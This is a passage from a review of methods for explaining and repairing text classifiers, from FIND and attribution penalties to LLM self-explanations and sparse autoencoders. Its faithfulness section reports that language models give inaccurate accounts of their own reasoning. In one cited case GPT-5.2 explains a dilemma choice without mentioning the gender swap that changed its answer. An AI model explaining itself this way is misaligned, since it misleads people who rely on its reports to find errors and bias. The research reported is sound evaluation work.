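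People then say which class the cloud is relevant to, if any. If they choose "positive" but the final layer counts the feature as evidence for "negative", FIND disables it with a mask:

p = softmax((W ⊙ Q) f + b)

Here f is the list of features, W and b are the final layer's weights, and ⊙ multiplies matching entries of two matrices. The mask Q has a column of zeros for each disabled feature and ones everywhere else. Only the final layer is then retrained, using the original data.

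Ten crowd workers judged each cloud, but the paper does not report how many took part in total. The first experiment tested the quality of their judgments on sentiment classifiers trained on only 500 restaurant reviews. Disabling the ten features the workers rated highest lowered macro F1, the average of the per-class F1 scores, from 0.732 to 0.676, while disabling the ten they rated lowest raised it to 0.743.

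This ranking did not work for an LSTM, where disabling the middle ten features hurt performance more than disabling the top ten. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues suggest that the word clouds may not have described the LSTM's features accurately. If so, even careful feedback would have helped little.

The second experiment tried to reduce gender bias in two tasks: deciding whether a biography describes a surgeon or a nurse, and detecting abusive posts. The measure of bias for false positives is

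gap = |FPR − FPR(men)| + |FPR − FPR(women)|

FPR is the false positive rate on all texts, and the other two are the rates on texts that mention men and texts that mention women. The gap for false negatives is calculated the same way. In the table, "strict rule" means that one annotator disabled every feature whose main phrases included a gendered word.

| Task and measure | Original | Crowd feedback | Strict rule |
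|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon or nurse, false positive gap | 0.250 | 0.163 | 0.118 |
| Surgeon or nurse, false negative gap | 0.338 | 0.149 | 0.085 |
| Surgeon or nurse, macro F1 | 0.950 | 0.934 | 0.933 |
| Abusive posts, false positive gap | 0.232 | 0.303 | 0.205 |
| Abusive posts, false negative gap | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.184 |
| Abusive posts, macro F1 | 0.783 | 0.770 | 0.743 |

Crowd feedback reduced the bias in the first task but increased it in the second. Many features responded to phrases that were both abusive and about women, and the workers kept them because they were relevant to abuse. After other features were removed, the classifier may have relied on these even more. The strict rule reduced both gaps, but it lowered macro F1 by four points.

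A third experiment tested the repaired classifiers on texts from a new source.

| Training texts | Test texts | Macro F1 before | Macro F1 after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts about atheism or Christianity | Posts from the same source | 0.853 | 0.828 |
| Posts about atheism or Christianity | Web pages on the same subjects | 0.731 | 0.799 |
| Clothing reviews | Clothing reviews | 0.862 | 0.856 |
| Clothing reviews | Digital music reviews | 0.695 | 0.701 |

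The religion classifiers had learned to treat people's names, such as "Keith" and "Gregg", as signs of atheism. These names help with posts from the same source but not with web pages, so we would expect removing a real shortcut to cause the small loss on the posts and the larger gain on the web pages. The clothing reviews had no such obvious shortcut, and the repair made little difference there.

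FIND would take much more work on a transformer. BERT has 768 features before its final layer, so collecting ten judgments per feature would take 7,680 answers instead of 300. A single feature may also respond to both useful and harmful patterns. For BERT, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues suggest disabling attention heads rather than features.

### Penalising attributions on chosen words

Developers can also discourage a transformer from relying on certain words by adding their attributions to the training loss. Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, did this with BERT classifiers that often mistook harmless mentions of social groups for hate speech. Their loss was

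L = L_task + α Σ φ(w)²

L_task is the usual classification loss, and the sum runs over the group names in the text, such as "Muslim" and "gay". φ(w) is the attribution of the name w, and α sets the strength of the penalty. With α = 0.1, an attribution of 1 adds 0.1 to the loss, and an attribution of 2 adds 0.4.

Kennedy and colleagues tried two attribution methods, ordinary occlusion and sampling-and-occlusion (SOC). SOC averages the effect of masking a word over many versions of the surrounding text generated by a language model. A penalty on the SOC score discourages the classifier from treating a group name as hateful in general, but the name can still matter in combination with other words, such as an insult. Both methods need only the classifier's outputs, but training with the penalty requires access to its weights.

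For comparison, they trained a classifier on texts with all 25 group names deleted. They tested every version on posts from Gab, a social network with a lot of hate speech, and on 12,500 *New York Times* articles that mention the groups. They assumed none of the articles was hate speech, so every "hate" label on an article counted as a false alarm. A classifier that never predicted hate would score 100% on the articles, so the results on both sets matter.

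Purohit, Iqbal and Mullick (2021), in *Reproducibility Report*, later repeated the experiment. The table gives results from both studies in percent.

| Training | F1 on Gab, original study | F1 on Gab, repeat | News accuracy, original study | News accuracy, repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 67.9 | 60.1 | 77.8 | 70.5 |
| Group names deleted | 63.4 | 57.8 | 89.8 | 84.4 |
| Occlusion penalty, α = 0.1 | 64.1 | 56.5 | 89.4 | 90.2 |
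| SOC penalty, α = 0.1 | 69.5 | 64.2 | 83.2 | 74.6 |

In both studies, every method reduced false alarms on the news articles. In the original study, deleting the names worked about as well as the occlusion penalty, and it requires no explanations. The SOC penalty's advantage is that it did not lower F1 on Gab, but its effect on the news articles was smaller. In the repeat, its gain on the news articles was 4.1 points, less than the standard deviation between training runs (5.7 points).

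A stronger SOC penalty (α = 1.0) did better in the original study, raising news accuracy to 90.1% with an F1 of 66.7%. The repeat did not test this setting on Gab, but it did test it on posts from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum. In the Stormfront tests, news accuracy rose from 92.3% to 95.4% in the original study but fell from 91.9% to 90.9% in the repeat. The evidence that SOC penalties work better than deleting the names is therefore mixed.

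Kennedy and colleagues also report that "muslim" fell 1,855 places in the ranking of words by SOC score. This is weak evidence of a repair because the penalty was designed to lower that score. The news articles are a better test because they show whether the labels improved.

### Letting users choose the words

Hartmann and Sonntag (2022), in *A survey on improving NLP models with human explanations*, give a more general form of this loss:

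L = L_task + Σ dist(a(i), â(i))

Here â(i) is the classifier's attribution for token i, a(i) is the target score that a person thinks the token should have, and dist measures the difference between the two. The penalty on group names is the case where the target is 0 for those names and other words have no target.

*XMD* (Lee, Kadakia and colleagues, 2022) is a web interface that lets users set the targets by clicking on words. It shows either gradient-based attributions for one training text or a ranking of words across the dataset. Removing a word sets its target to 0, and adding a word sets it to 1. XMD then retrains the classifier with the extra loss.

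XMD's single-text view shows only training texts that the classifier labels correctly, because a user's reasons for the gold label would not match attributions for a wrong label. A user who wants to start from a mistake must instead look for the suspicious word in the ranking across the dataset.

To test XMD, Lee and colleagues trained a transformer on film-review sentences from SST and measured its accuracy on SST and three other review datasets.

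| Extra loss | SST | Amazon products | Yelp restaurants | Longer film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.4 | 89.1 | 89.0 | 82.0 |
| Squared difference | 94.7 | 88.4 | 91.8 | 94.5 |
| Absolute difference | 94.0 | 92.3 | 94.4 | 94.0 |

These gains on new data are large, but the feedback came from existing annotations of the important words in SST rather than from users. The results show what thorough feedback can achieve, and real users may provide less. A similar test on hate speech used a list of group names in place of the feedback. None of the six variants improved accuracy on all three new datasets.

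Two graduate students also annotated 50 texts. Marking the important words took them about 60 seconds per text with XMD and 110 seconds without it. This is promising, but a test with two people can't show how much time other users would save.

### Removing a bias or hiding it

A penalty lowers the attributions of the chosen words, but the classifier could still be biased. It might rely on related words, such as "mosque" instead of "Muslim", or use the penalised word in a way the attribution misses.

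Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, investigated this with BERT and other models that classify toxic comments. To measure bias in one prediction, they changed the group that the comment mentions:

u(x) = |f(x) − average of f(x′)|

Here f is the probability of the predicted class, and each x′ is a copy of the comment with a different group named. If a comment about Muslims gets a toxic probability of 0.70, and the versions about Christians and Jews get 0.40 and 0.50, which average 0.45, then u is |0.70 − 0.45|, or 0.25.

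They first checked whether attributions could identify biased predictions. Occlusion worked best on BERT, and the L2 norms of the gradient and of gradient × input also did well. Taking the mean of a gradient's entries worked much worse, as it did with planted shortcuts. Kernel SHAP needs the same access as occlusion but was not among the best methods, so access does not explain the ranking. Occlusion also has an advantage in this test because it measures the effect of removing a group name, which is similar to the effect of replacing it that u measures.

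Attributions were less useful for choosing the fairest of several classifiers. Calculating u on a validation set predicted fairness better and often took less computation. Attributions are hard to compare across classifiers, possibly because training to reduce bias also changes the attributions.

Wang and colleagues then trained classifiers with penalties on the attributions of group names. The most consistent improvement was that the classifiers missed toxic comments at more similar rates across groups, usually with little loss of accuracy. Penalties on attention or on the L2 norm of gradient × input gave the best overall results. However, they chose the penalty strength separately for each fairness measure, so a single classifier may not achieve all the gains.

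Other remedies also involved trade-offs. Training BERT on copies of comments with the groups swapped reduced the average u for race from 3.17 to 0.50 percentage points, but the measure of how unevenly the model missed toxic comments about different groups rose from 10.0 to 18.5. Combining such remedies with attribution penalties worked better than using either alone.

The penalties made attention much worse at identifying biased predictions in the repaired classifiers, especially when the penalty was on attention itself. Occlusion and most methods based on L2 norms still worked. A team that penalises attention should therefore look for remaining bias with another method, or swap the group names and compare the outputs.

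### Training on human reasons

Developers can also train a classifier to use the words that people consider important, rather than discouraging it from using certain words. The HateXplain dataset supports this training with about 20,000 annotated social media posts. Three annotators labelled each post as normal, offensive or hate speech and marked the words, called rationales, that justified the label.

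In *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation—Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization*, Talukdar, Sarwat and Rusert (2026) trained RoBERTa to predict the marked words as well as the label. They also tried to remove information about the targeted group from the vector the model uses to classify the post. The table gives accuracy, the agreement between integrated gradients and the marked words, and the difference in agreement between the best and worst groups.

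| Training | Accuracy | Agreement | Difference between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 74.8% | 0.55 | 0.058 |
| Labels and rationales | 75.6% | 0.58 | 0.052 |
| Labels, with group information removed | 75.9% | 0.56 | 0.036 |
| All three | 76.3% | 0.59 | 0.030 |

Adding rationales raised accuracy by 0.8 points, or about 16 posts in a test set of 2,000. The paper's main comparison gives a much lower accuracy for training on labels alone, 69.2%, so the full method's gain is 7.0 points over that baseline but only 1.5 points over the higher one. The higher agreement shows that the explanations became more plausible, but the study did not measure whether they became more faithful. It also tested the classifiers only on HateXplain, so it offers no evidence that the repair helps on texts from other sources.

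Annotators often disagree about which words matter. *Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways to combine their choices. A majority rationale keeps a word if at least half of the annotators marked it. A soft rationale gives each word a score that reflects how many marked it. If one annotator in three marks "idiot", the majority rationale leaves it out, while the soft rationale can give it a score of about 0.33.

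They trained BERT's attention to match these rationales on HateXplain and on 7,000 Portuguese comments about Brazilian politicians. The next table includes a variant trained to match randomly sampled words. The soft version also used soft labels, which give the share of annotators' votes for each label.

| Labels and rationales | Accuracy, HateXplain | Accuracy, Portuguese | Distance from annotators' votes, HateXplain |
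|---|---|---|---|
| Majority labels, majority rationales | 69.6% | 90.4% | 0.180 |
| Soft labels, soft rationales | 68.4% | 90.9% | 0.120 |
| Majority labels, random words | 65.9% | 90.4% | 0.131 |

Soft training hardly changed accuracy, and the small differences may be due to chance because each result comes from a single random seed. It brought the predicted probabilities closer to the annotators' votes, but training on random words achieved most of the same improvement. The improvement may therefore have little to do with representing disagreement. In Portuguese, random words gave the same accuracy as majority rationales, although the resulting explanations matched the words people chose much less closely.

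Disagreement between annotators can also make it unclear what counts as an error. Two annotators called one HateXplain post about immigration hate speech, and the third called it offensive. The classifier trained on majority rationales predicted hate speech. The version with soft training gave "offensive" a probability of 0.7 and highlighted "refugees" and "idiot", which only the third annotator had marked. Muscato and colleagues take this as a sign that soft training captures a wider range of reasons, but an ordinary accuracy test would count the "offensive" prediction as a mistake.

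### Whether explanations help people notice mistakes

Users of a classifier often have to decide whether to accept a particular answer. Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024), in *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, studied this decision with 136 people and a model that answered questions about short texts. Half of the answers were wrong by design. Some participants saw words highlighted by integrated gradients or layer-wise relevance propagation, some saw words highlighted by people, and others saw written explanations or no explanation.

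Participants found human highlights more helpful than machine highlights. But participants who were more satisfied with the explanations and trusted the model more tended to perform worse. Integrated gradients received the lowest ratings for helpfulness, quality, satisfaction and trust, yet the group that saw these explanations had the highest score. Two groups without explanations also scored higher than the groups that saw human highlights, relevance propagation or explanations from ChatGPT. These differences between groups were not statistically significant, so they do not show that integrated gradients or having no explanation is best.

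Pafla and colleagues describe a dilemma in which a convincing explanation helps people when the answer is right but can persuade them to accept a wrong one. The study's high error rate probably strengthened the link between trust and poor performance, because someone who accepted every answer would be right only 50% of the time, compared with 95% for a model that is 95% accurate. The study also tested question answering, so the results may differ for text classification.

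Other evidence also suggests that explanations give users limited help. Pafla and colleagues cite a review that found only nine suitable studies among hundreds. On classification tasks, people who saw explanations did not perform significantly better than people who saw only the model's answer. However, Wang and colleagues report from their own human study that attributions can help people check hate-speech predictions for bias. This task is narrower because the auditor already knows to look for group names.

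According to Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, explanations of a poor model lower users' trust and increase their frustration, especially if they cannot give feedback. The evidence is mixed on whether giving feedback restores trust, and one study found that it lowered trust even when the model improved. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni therefore consider it safer to collect feedback from developers or subject experts than from end users, although some faults are discovered only when end users report them.

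## What changes when the classifier is a large language model?

Most of the classifiers discussed so far are about the size of BERT, and researchers could usually read their weights or retrain them. Large language models cost much more to run, and many companies offer theirs only as a paid service that hides the internals. But unlike BERT, these models can write explanations of their own answers.

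### Prompting and fine-tuning

A developer can prompt or fine-tune a language model to classify texts. Prompting means writing an instruction such as "Answer only positive or negative", adding the text, and reading the label from the reply. Fine-tuning trains the model on labelled texts, as with BERT, but the model can learn to write the label without a new classification layer.

Someone who fine-tunes an open model can explain it in much the same way as BERT. They have the weights and the training texts, so they can compute gradients, look for shortcuts in the data and retrain. A prompted model has no training set for the task, but its mistakes can come from the prompt. For example, vague category descriptions may have caused errors in the zero-shot classification of medical abstracts.

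The prompt is part of the input, so an investigator can mask parts of it too. If a prompt contains ten worked examples, 11 calls are enough to measure how removing each one changes a wrong answer. The investigator can then rewrite a misleading example and retest within minutes.

A large language model generates the label as a word, which complicates token scores. The model computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary, so some probability can go to words that are not labels. For example, it might give "positive" 0.70 and "negative" 0.30. With one input word masked, these fall to 0.35 and 0.15, and the remaining 0.50 goes to other replies, such as a request for more text. Occlusion on the probability of "positive" gives the masked word a score of 0.35, although the odds between the two labels have not changed. Explaining the difference between the two label words' logits avoids this problem.

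Gradient methods can explain the same logits if the weights are public. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) presents one such method, Grad-ELLM, which can explain why a model generated the word "Negative". It combines the gradient of that word's logit with a measure of how strongly the model attends to each input token. But if the model writes out its reasoning before the label, a gradient taken at the label treats that reasoning as fixed, even though a different input would have led to different reasoning.

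A prompted model can also refuse to answer or ignore the instruction. In *Diagnosing Failure Patterns in Large Language Models*, Beekman (2026) sorts evidence of such failures into symptoms, signs and failure patterns, but tested the scheme on summarisation and simplification, not classification.

### Explaining a closed model

Users cannot compute gradients through closed services, and some of these services return no probabilities either. In *X-MuTeST*, Rehman, Kasu and colleagues (2026) prompted GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and a Mistral model to detect hate speech and list the words that justified each label. They could not compute their two faithfulness measures for these models because the replies contained no probabilities. Llama's weights are public, so in its case the probabilities were missing because of how they used the model.

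Anchors and counterfactual edits still work when the model returns only labels. An investigator can also estimate a label's probability by sending the same prompt many times and counting the answers. In the "hardly funny" example, masking "hardly" lowered the probability of "positive" from 0.7 to 0.6. If the service draws its replies at random with those probabilities, the investigator needs about 180 replies for each version for the difference to be twice its standard error. If the service always returns the most probable label, this method can't estimate the probability because every reply is the same.

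LIME and SHAP work if the service returns probabilities, but they are slow. Roitman gives a range of half a second to five seconds per decision for large language models. At that speed, LIME's default of 5,000 copies would take between 42 minutes and seven hours if the calls ran one after another. Long instructions also add many tokens because every copy repeats them. With 1,000 tokens of instructions and a 30-token text, LIME would send 5.15 million tokens to explain one label, while occlusion would send about 32,000. For a long document, masking whole sentences first reduces the number of calls. A document of 40 sentences takes 41 calls, and the investigator can then mask single words in the sentences that affect the label.

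*RoPE-LIME* (Picov and Goru, 2026) reduces calls to the closed model by using a smaller open model for the scoring. It keeps the closed model's answer fixed and measures how the probability the smaller model assigns to that answer changes as words are removed from the input. Picov and Goru tested the method on question answering. When explaining a classification mistake, the main risk is that the scores describe the smaller model, which might not have made the same mistake or might have made it for another reason.

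### PLEX: learning to predict LIME and SHAP scores

*PLEX* (Rahulamathavan, Farooq and De Silva, 2025) avoids perturbing each new text by training a small network to predict the scores that LIME or SHAP would give. The network passes BERT's final vectors for the classification token and for a word through the same two layers. The word's score is the cosine similarity of the two outputs, which lies between −1 and 1. Training brings this similarity closer to the LIME or SHAP score, with extra weight on words whose scores are far from zero.

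The PLEX paper trained separate networks for four tasks: detecting emotions, fake news, fake news about COVID-19, and signs of depression. Each network used about 400 sentences per class. Although the paper's title refers to large language models, all four classifiers were fine-tuned versions of BERT or RoBERTa. PLEX needs the classifier's internal vectors, so it cannot explain a closed model that returns only text.

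The paper's headline figure for PLEX's agreement with LIME and SHAP is 92%, described as a minimum in the abstract but a maximum in the introduction. In the detailed results, agreement varies by measure. On emotions, PLEX and LIME chose the same top word in nearly 80% of sentences, but their top three words overlapped by only about 50%. On depression, PLEX and SHAP gave the same sign to more than 75% of all words, and to 98% of words with scores of at least 0.05 in magnitude. Removing up to four of PLEX's top words lowered accuracy about as much as removing those chosen by the original methods.

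PLEX explained a short sentence in 0.52 seconds, while LIME and SHAP took 5.67 seconds using 256 altered copies of the sentence. But preparing the LIME version of PLEX took about seven hours per task, so it would save time only after about 4,900 such sentences.

PLEX may also be less reliable on misclassified texts. The emotion classifier was 96.2% accurate, so if it did equally well on the 2,400 training sentences, it misclassified only about 90 of them. The network therefore had few examples of LIME's scores for misclassified texts. Even if it learned to match LIME perfectly, it would reproduce LIME's errors.

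### Asking the model for its reasons

The easiest explanation to get for a language model's label is one the model writes itself. These self-explanations tend to be plausible, even when the labels are poor. On Hindi posts, Llama 3.1's lists of hateful words matched human annotations almost as well as those of the best system Rehman and colleagues tested (F1 of 0.426 versus 0.434). Yet its labels were only 51.7% accurate, while labeling every post "not hate" would have been correct for about 66% of the dataset.

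*From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) argues that the faithfulness of a language model's explanations of its own labels is questionable. The model generates an explanation in the same way as any other text, without a record of how it reached the label. Asking for an explanation can also change the label. The paper cites studies in which people found self-explanations persuasive when the answer was wrong, which is a serious risk for someone investigating mistakes.

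One way to test a self-explanation is to change the text as it suggests and see whether the label flips. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, did this with two sizes of Tulu-2, an older model based on Llama 2. They either asked the model for the most important word and hid it, or asked the model to change one word so that the label would flip. They then trained the models on better explanations and repeated the test. The table gives the percentage of explanations that flipped the label before and after this training.

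| Model and explanation | Tweets, sentiment | Sentence pairs | News topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, most important word | 12.0 → 30.0 | 19.9 → 45.7 | 24.8 → 19.9 |
| 7B, one-word edit | 17.3 → 24.1 | 7.6 → 17.0 | 8.7 → 24.9 |
| 13B, most important word | 14.0 → 25.5 | 17.7 → 29.9 | 18.5 → 28.1 |
| 13B, one-word edit | 30.3 → 59.5 | 24.3 → 19.2 | 4.9 → 41.7 |

The figures before training are low partly because, in many texts, no single word is enough to flip the label. Doi and colleagues built the training explanations by using occlusion to find the word with the largest effect. On 1,000 tweets, hiding that word flipped the 7B model's label 34.2% of the time, while hiding the word the model named before training flipped it 12.4% of the time. With two labels, no other single word could flip the label more often than the one occlusion picks, so 34.2% was the highest possible score. The untrained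 model reached about a third of that, and training brought it fairly close to the limit.

The trained model has in effect learned to predict its own occlusion scores, much as PLEX learns to predict LIME scores. This gives quick explanations, but it requires access to the weights, and anyone with that access can also run occlusion directly.

Herrewijnen and colleagues object to this kind of test because a language model may still answer "negative" after every sentiment word is removed, or may refuse to label the damaged text. They add that answers can vary between runs or change after an edit as small as a comma. Repeating the original prompt and making some irrelevant edits would show how often the label changes without a meaningful edit.

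The investigator should also check the edited text in a new conversation. *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (2025) found that leaving the first answer and the request for an edit in view had a large effect on the model's next prediction. An edit that changes the prediction may still reveal little about the cause if it is too broad. In an example from *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), a review that calls a film dull, predictable and unengaging becomes "The movie was engaging, enjoyable, and pleasantly surprising". The edit removes all three criticisms, so we cannot tell which of them mattered.

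**Testing whether the explanation predicts other answers.** Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, reach a more favourable conclusion with a different test. If an explanation is faithful, it should help an observer predict what the model will answer in similar cases. They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude 4.5, on 7,000 pairs of similar cases that differed in at most two features. Most were records from datasets on health, income or business, written out as text, and each called for one of two answers. Five other language models acted as observers, first without the explanation and then with it. The score is

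gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise the observers' accuracy from 80% to 86%, the gain is 0.06/0.20, or 30% of the possible improvement. The 18 models' gains ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%. A model's own explanations also helped more than explanations from other models that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger. This is evidence that a language model has information about its own decisions that an outsider lacks.

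However, 5% to 15% of the explanations led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one traffic dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to drive on and kill four men instead of swerving and killing four women, and explained that it would not take active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and women, it swerved, although its explanation had not mentioned gender. Each model answered each case only once, so random variation may account for some of the misleading cases. The records also list only a few separate facts, such as age and blood pressure, and the cause of a label may be harder to name when the input is ordinary prose.

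In *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations*, Patil (2025) found that DeepSeek-R1's explanations of wrong labels mentioned more words that counted against the label than its explanations of right labels did. The model classified film reviews, news and encyclopaedia entries, and made about 4,200 errors. Patil identified the words for and against each label from the coefficients of linear classifiers trained on the same tasks.

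This might suggest that self-explanations of errors contain a warning sign, but the measurement may be flawed. Patil describes "against" as relative to the linear classifier's label, not DeepSeek-R1's. Suppose the linear classifier correctly chooses "sports" and DeepSeek-R1 chooses "business" because of the word "profit". An explanation that mentions "profit" then cites a word against "sports", as any sensible argument for "business" would. The pattern could therefore appear even if the explanations only justified whatever label DeepSeek-R1 had chosen. A separate test does show that these words affect the labels. Accuracy on news articles was 87.7% after removing them, compared with 85.4% after removing random words.

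### Sparse autoencoders

With access to a model's activations, an investigator can look for concepts instead of words. A single number in an activation vector usually responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites the vector as a combination of a few features from a much larger set:

a = TopK(W₁h + b₁), ĥ = W₂a + b₂

Here h is a token's activation vector, a lists the strengths of the features, and ĥ is the reconstruction. TopK keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. Training makes ĥ as close to h as possible. People then name a feature by reading the texts that activate it most strongly.

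*Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) applies this to a BERT classifier that sorts news into four topics. The autoencoder turns each vector of 768 numbers into 6,144 features, of which eight can be active at once. One feature responds to sports statistics and another to hostages. The paper's tool, SAEfarer, ranks the features by the errors that accompany them. A user can ask, for example, which feature has the highest share of articles about science and technology that the classifier labelled "business". Users can therefore find groups of similar mistakes without first guessing a suspicious word.

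The ranking counts a weak activation the same as a strong one, and weak ones are less reliable. For example, a feature for the Space Shuttle also activated weakly on "shuttled" in a story unrelated to space. Five PhD students who tried the tool found features with high error rates where the classifier's confusion seemed reasonable. Because the tool showed only short snippets, they could not tell whether the classifier or the gold label was wrong.

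Kerrigan and colleagues note that their rankings are correlations. To test a feature's effect, an investigator can set it to zero and run the rest of the model. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses a similar step for repair. It trains a small classifier to detect an irrelevant signal, finds the features this classifier relies on most, and removes them from the input of a second classifier, which predicts people's professions.

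### SHAP scores for features

It would help if SHAP could pick out which of the thousands of features matter. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) tested this in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, using film-review sentences, GPT-2 and an autoencoder with 32,768 features. They trained a small neural network to predict sentiment from 116 of the features and scored each one with SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient × input. Then they strengthened each feature inside GPT-2 and measured how much this changed the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word.

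The three methods agreed fairly well with one another, with rank correlations between 0.42 and 0.80. They agreed much less with the measured effects:

| Method | Correlation with the size of the effect | Correlation with its direction |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.28 | −0.16 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.28 | −0.05 |
| Gradient × input | 0.20 | −0.03 |

Only the values of 0.28 were statistically significant after correcting for multiple tests. An investigator who trusted a feature because all three methods ranked it highly could easily be wrong about its effect on GPT-2.

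The SHAP scores concern the small sentiment network, while the effects concern GPT-2's choice of next word. The two models may use the features differently, so the gap between scores and effects does not show that SHAP misdescribed the sentiment network. Xie and Al-Moubayed chose this design because people usually want to learn about the language model. A test on the small network's own output would show how much of the gap comes from comparing two different models.

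They also edited 100 pairs of sentences so that the source of the change was known. When they added a clause expressing sentiment to a neutral sentence, SHAP ranked a feature that had changed above one that had not 79.2% of the time. When they deleted the only sentiment word from a sentence, it did so 52.0% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The deletions did move GPT-2's preference in the expected direction in 77% of cases, so they had an effect that SHAP could not locate.

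Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many features. Another possible reason is that they seem to have scored the edited sentence, where the features for the deleted word may no longer be active. An investigator who has both versions can score the original instead. But a text that never contained the missing evidence, such as an insult with no openly hateful word, has no earlier version to score.
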